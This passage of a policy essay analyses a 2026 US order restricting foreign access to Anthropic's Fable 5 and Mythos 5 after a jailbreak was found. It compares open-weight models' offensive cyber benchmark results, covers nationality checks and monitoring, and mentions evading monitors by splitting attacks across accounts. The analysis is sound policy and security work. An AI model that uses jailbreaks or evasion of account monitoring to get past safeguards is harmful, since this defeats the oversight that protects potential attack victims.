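The order also gave Anthropic time to fix the jailbreak. The value of that time depends on the kind of jailbreak. Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets the model to answer requests in this margin, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. A company can leave its model online while it fixes a minor jailbreak. A universal one is much more urgent, but according to Anthropic, nobody had found one for Fable 5 by June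 30.

This benefit does not apply to Mythos 5. Anthropic deliberately gave that model fewer safeguards, so neither the way around Fable 5's safeguards nor the new classifier affected it. The case for restricting Mythos 5 therefore had to depend on the risk of diversion to hostile users. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The wording suggests that the risks had fallen, but the public commitments do not explain how they could have fallen so quickly.

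Some of the commitments only continued earlier work. Anthropic did add a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and a program that invites outside researchers to submit them, but officials could have asked for both without shutting anything down. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 without receiving an order, although it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The threat of an order may therefore be enough to get such commitments, but companies will only believe the threat if the government is willing to carry it out.

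### Could attackers get the same abilities elsewhere?

A ban on one product achieves little if the people it shuts out can get another that is just as good. In Anthropic's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Amazon's report and produced the same demonstration of an attack. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes Kimi, released the weights of its coding version on June 12, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.7-Code* (2026). If Anthropic tested that version or something close to it, a hacker in Toronto who lost Fable 5 that night could have downloaded an adequate replacement for finding these flaws and demonstrating the attack.

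Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Independent testers who compared hacking abilities more broadly found open-weight models not far behind the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The US government's testing center, CAISI, put one of the two, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind leading American models across a wider range of subjects.

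AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If the models Anthropic released in June had the same lead, open-weight models would catch up between October 2026 and January 2027. Even a perfectly enforced ban on foreign use could not have kept those abilities from attackers much beyond then. AISI warns, however, that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

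Attacking with open-weight models is also cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

#### Kimi K3

Moonshot released a much stronger model, Kimi K3, on July 16, about two weeks after Fable 5 came back. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 ranked above Opus 4.8 in a general comparison by the evaluator Arena while costing 40 percent less, and that it beat Fable 5 in Arena's tests of front-end coding. Moonshot published the weights on July 27 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). They take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so they fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive, though running the model takes far more expensive hardware.

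K3 was much less impressive at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two main tests. In ExploitBench, the model receives one of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and tries to turn it into a working attack. The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

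| Test | Kimi K3 | The most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws turned into attacks that can run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the right-hand column shows abilities well beyond what an ordinary Fable 5 subscriber could use. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In July, a hacker could therefore choose between K3, which was weaker but would try almost anything, and a stronger model that refused to help with attacks.

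A jailbreak changes that choice only if it unlocks something K3 can't do. The one Amazon found apparently did not, so cutting off foreign users gained little. If a jailbreak had given subscribers the abilities in the right-hand column, which no open-weight model offered in July, stopping access quickly could have prevented serious attacks. K3 is still dangerous, since it completed the whole network attack once, although the simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a path for an attacker.

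The results also suggest that honest customers would lose less by switching to K3 than sophisticated attackers would. A Polish company that wants help building web pages could switch from Fable 5 to K3 and lose little, but a foreign intelligence service that wants Mythos 5 to write attacks on Chrome would lose more. A long ban on foreign use might therefore drive away harmless customers first, while still denying dangerous ones something valuable.

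This makes the government's case look better, because export controls exist partly to preserve such a lead. But David Sacks, who had defended the June order, responded to K3 by warning against too much regulation, writing "This is how you lose the AI race," according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*.

### What the order cost

#### Security teams

The best-known protest was an open letter that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organized on June 14. Nearly 150 security executives and experts had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, that Anthropic's models were good but "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

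These claims partly conflict. If other models are nearly as good as Anthropic's, defenders lost little when Anthropic switched its models off, but if Anthropic's are much better, attackers had more to gain from them.

Security teams using Fable 5 lost little, since Opus 4.8 already handled most of their hacking-related requests and stayed online throughout. The greater loss was Mythos 5. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations earlier in June, according to Bloomberg Government.

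The signatories' fear about the future may matter more than those lost weeks. Stamos told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research." A model that can explain how to fix a flaw can usually also help someone exploit it, so developers who fear another order could make their models refuse both kinds of request. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who had read Amazon's report, thought any fix for the jailbreak would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic's new classifier blocks more harmless requests, which supports her prediction.

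Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not." This is true of attackers who use downloaded models, but less true of those who need a closed model on an American server, because they lost access too.

#### Foreign researchers

Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States could not lawfully use Mythos 5 for two weeks or Fable 5 for 18 days. Rozenshtein had warned that such a control could hinder the repair and eventually make it harder for American labs to hire from abroad. The ban did not prevent the repair, since Anthropic finished its new classifier before the controls ended. But it may have slowed the work, because foreign engineers who could not use Fable 5 could not easily test a fix for it.

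Two weeks would probably not persuade many researchers to leave the country, but the possibility of another letter could hurt recruitment. An engineer choosing between jobs in San Francisco and Paris would have to consider that a private letter from the Commerce Department could cut her off from her own work overnight.

#### Customers and governments abroad

Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been testing Anthropic's model when it became unavailable (quoted in Bracy). The European Commission said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and called the order another illustration of why Europe needed more technology of its own (Foo and Bayer, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). Andrea Renda, research director at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune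 (2026) that the other six members of the G7 were "quite annoyed and upset."

The leaders of those countries met President Trump in Evian, France, from June 15 to 17. French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognized the danger of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist," Newsday reported. According to Deutsche Welle (2026), he also warned that "we won't buy any models" from companies whose products someone could switch off overnight.

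*At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports that the G7 discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" outside the United States, which could be countries or companies, use advanced American models. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly, and argued that both sides would benefit if Europe could use the best models. Her remarks suggest that European governments objected less to restricting dangerous models than to treating Americans differently from everyone else.

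In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, rejects the idea that Washington deliberately used a "kill switch" against Europe. He thinks the order may have been a response to a real security problem, even if a misguided one. The facts partly support him, since the order treated every foreign country alike and Americans lost the models too. But a hospital in London has to plan for losing a model whatever the reason. *Dependence Day?*, from the French AI and Digital Council, makes a similar argument, treating the suspension as proof that a long-discussed threat was real.

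Most of this evidence is what politicians and experts said within a few days, and it does not show how many customers left. Europe was also trying to depend less on American technology before the order. The Commission had proposed a package of measures for chips, cloud services and AI earlier in June, so the order probably strengthened an existing policy. The Next Web (2026) reports that French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, the French AI developer, soon after the order.

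Some of the cost of the order will not appear in sales figures. Brian Hengesbaugh, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, advised companies to plan for AI models becoming unavailable. A bank that stays with Anthropic might still pay for a second supplier and test all its tools on both models.

### Why checking nationality is hard

The controls would have burdened Americans much less if Anthropic could have told them apart from foreigners. But most online services have no reason to ask for nationality. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people sign up with little more than an email address, and that commercial software can easily disguise a user's location.

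To follow the June 12 order without shutting everyone out, Anthropic would have needed a system roughly like this:

1. Each user proves who they are and, if they are not a US citizen, what immigration status they have.
2. Anthropic checks from time to time that the same person is still using the account, since people lend each other passwords.
3. Businesses check their employees and contractors, and give access only to those who qualify.
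4. Companies that build the model into their own products check *their* customers too.
5. Everyone updates these records when someone changes jobs or immigration status.

Steps 3 and 4 may be the hardest. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a company might have to control every internal tool and automated agent that sends requests to a restricted model. Suppose an American retailer has a program that uses Fable 5 to draft replies to customer complaints. A Canadian employee who can see the drafts may have indirect access to the model, even though no person typed the requests.

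Mistakes would also be common at this scale. If a service had 200 million users and its checks were right 99 percent of the time, it would misclassify two million people. Letting in a foreigner by mistake could be an export violation, so the company would have a strong reason to refuse anyone whose documents were unclear.

Checking users' immigration status would considerably reduce their privacy. The Export Administration Regulations do not treat refugees as foreign persons, so a refugee in the US could keep using the model, but only by showing an AI company proof of asylum. The company could then link people's legal identities to what they ask a chatbot about their health or marriages. Anthropic already kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help investigate jailbreaks, a change it said carried "real costs for us with customers." Adding immigration records would make that data more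 sensitive and more attractive to thieves.

An outside service could reduce the problem by checking a person's documents and telling Anthropic only whether that person qualifies, but the service would still have to hold or inspect the documents, and users would have to trust it. Checking employers instead, as Commerce did with Annex A, is much simpler for a hundred organizations but does not work for individual subscribers.

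Even good nationality checks would do little against the foreign intelligence officers whom the June letter was meant to stop, since they could steal an account or pay an American to open one. The R Street Institute notes that the order did not stop an American from using the model and forwarding the answers abroad. The checks would therefore mainly burden honest users, though they might stop less determined attackers.

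### Do export controls need a physical chokepoint?

The R Street Institute argues more broadly that export controls work only where goods must pass through physical chokepoints that officials can control. Officials can record a machine's serial number, assess the building where its buyer will keep it, and visit later to check that it is still there. A model used over the internet has no crate or foreign warehouse to inspect, so on this view, a control designed for machines gives officials no way to find out who is using the model or for what.

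But closed models do have a chokepoint, because their weights stay on servers that a few companies control, and every request has to pass through those servers. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, compares American control of the models to China's control of magnets and Iran's power over the Strait of Hormuz. He writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the June order showed that the United States could open or close this "critical chokepoint" as it saw fit.

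Froman seems to be right that officials can stop access. One letter cut off users on every continent within hours, which no inspector could do with machines already in foreign factories. The R Street Institute is also right that officials could not easily cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans too.

The chokepoint also loses value as competitors catch up. Once Moonshot published K3's weights, neither American officials nor Moonshot could stop people from using them. Froman expects users abroad to choose between American models they might lose access to and slightly weaker ones, mostly from China, that carry other risks. Each use of the chokepoint makes the weaker models more attractive, so the government has reason to save it for the most serious dangers.

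### Stolen weights and misused models

The main danger for weights is theft, which permanently ends the developer's control over the stolen copy. AISI describes a similar loss when a developer publishes a model's weights, since the developer can no longer ban users or withdraw the model.

A license requirement mainly affects honest companies, by controlling where they may store model weights and which foreign employees may handle them. It does not stop thieves, who would not apply for a license, but it can reduce the number of sites they might attack. The weights still need good security at every site, including those in the United States. The public terms of the June order included no rules for this security.

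When a model is used online, the main danger is misuse by someone with an account. The developer can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, including those that seem to be distilling the model. It can also repair its safeguards without taking anything back from users. These methods work as well against American criminals as against foreign spies, whereas the June order did not restrict Americans in the United States, even those with a working jailbreak.

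Monitoring has drawbacks beyond the gatekeeper role that worries Reddie. To monitor thoroughly, a company has to examine private conversations, and it will sometimes suspect a student who is only doing computer security homework. An attack is also hard to notice if a spy divides the work among dozens of accounts.

Intelligence agencies can help with this because they may know which accounts or front companies belong to a foreign intelligence service. If officials had this information in June, an order limited to those accounts would have dealt with the known danger without cutting off a hospital in London.
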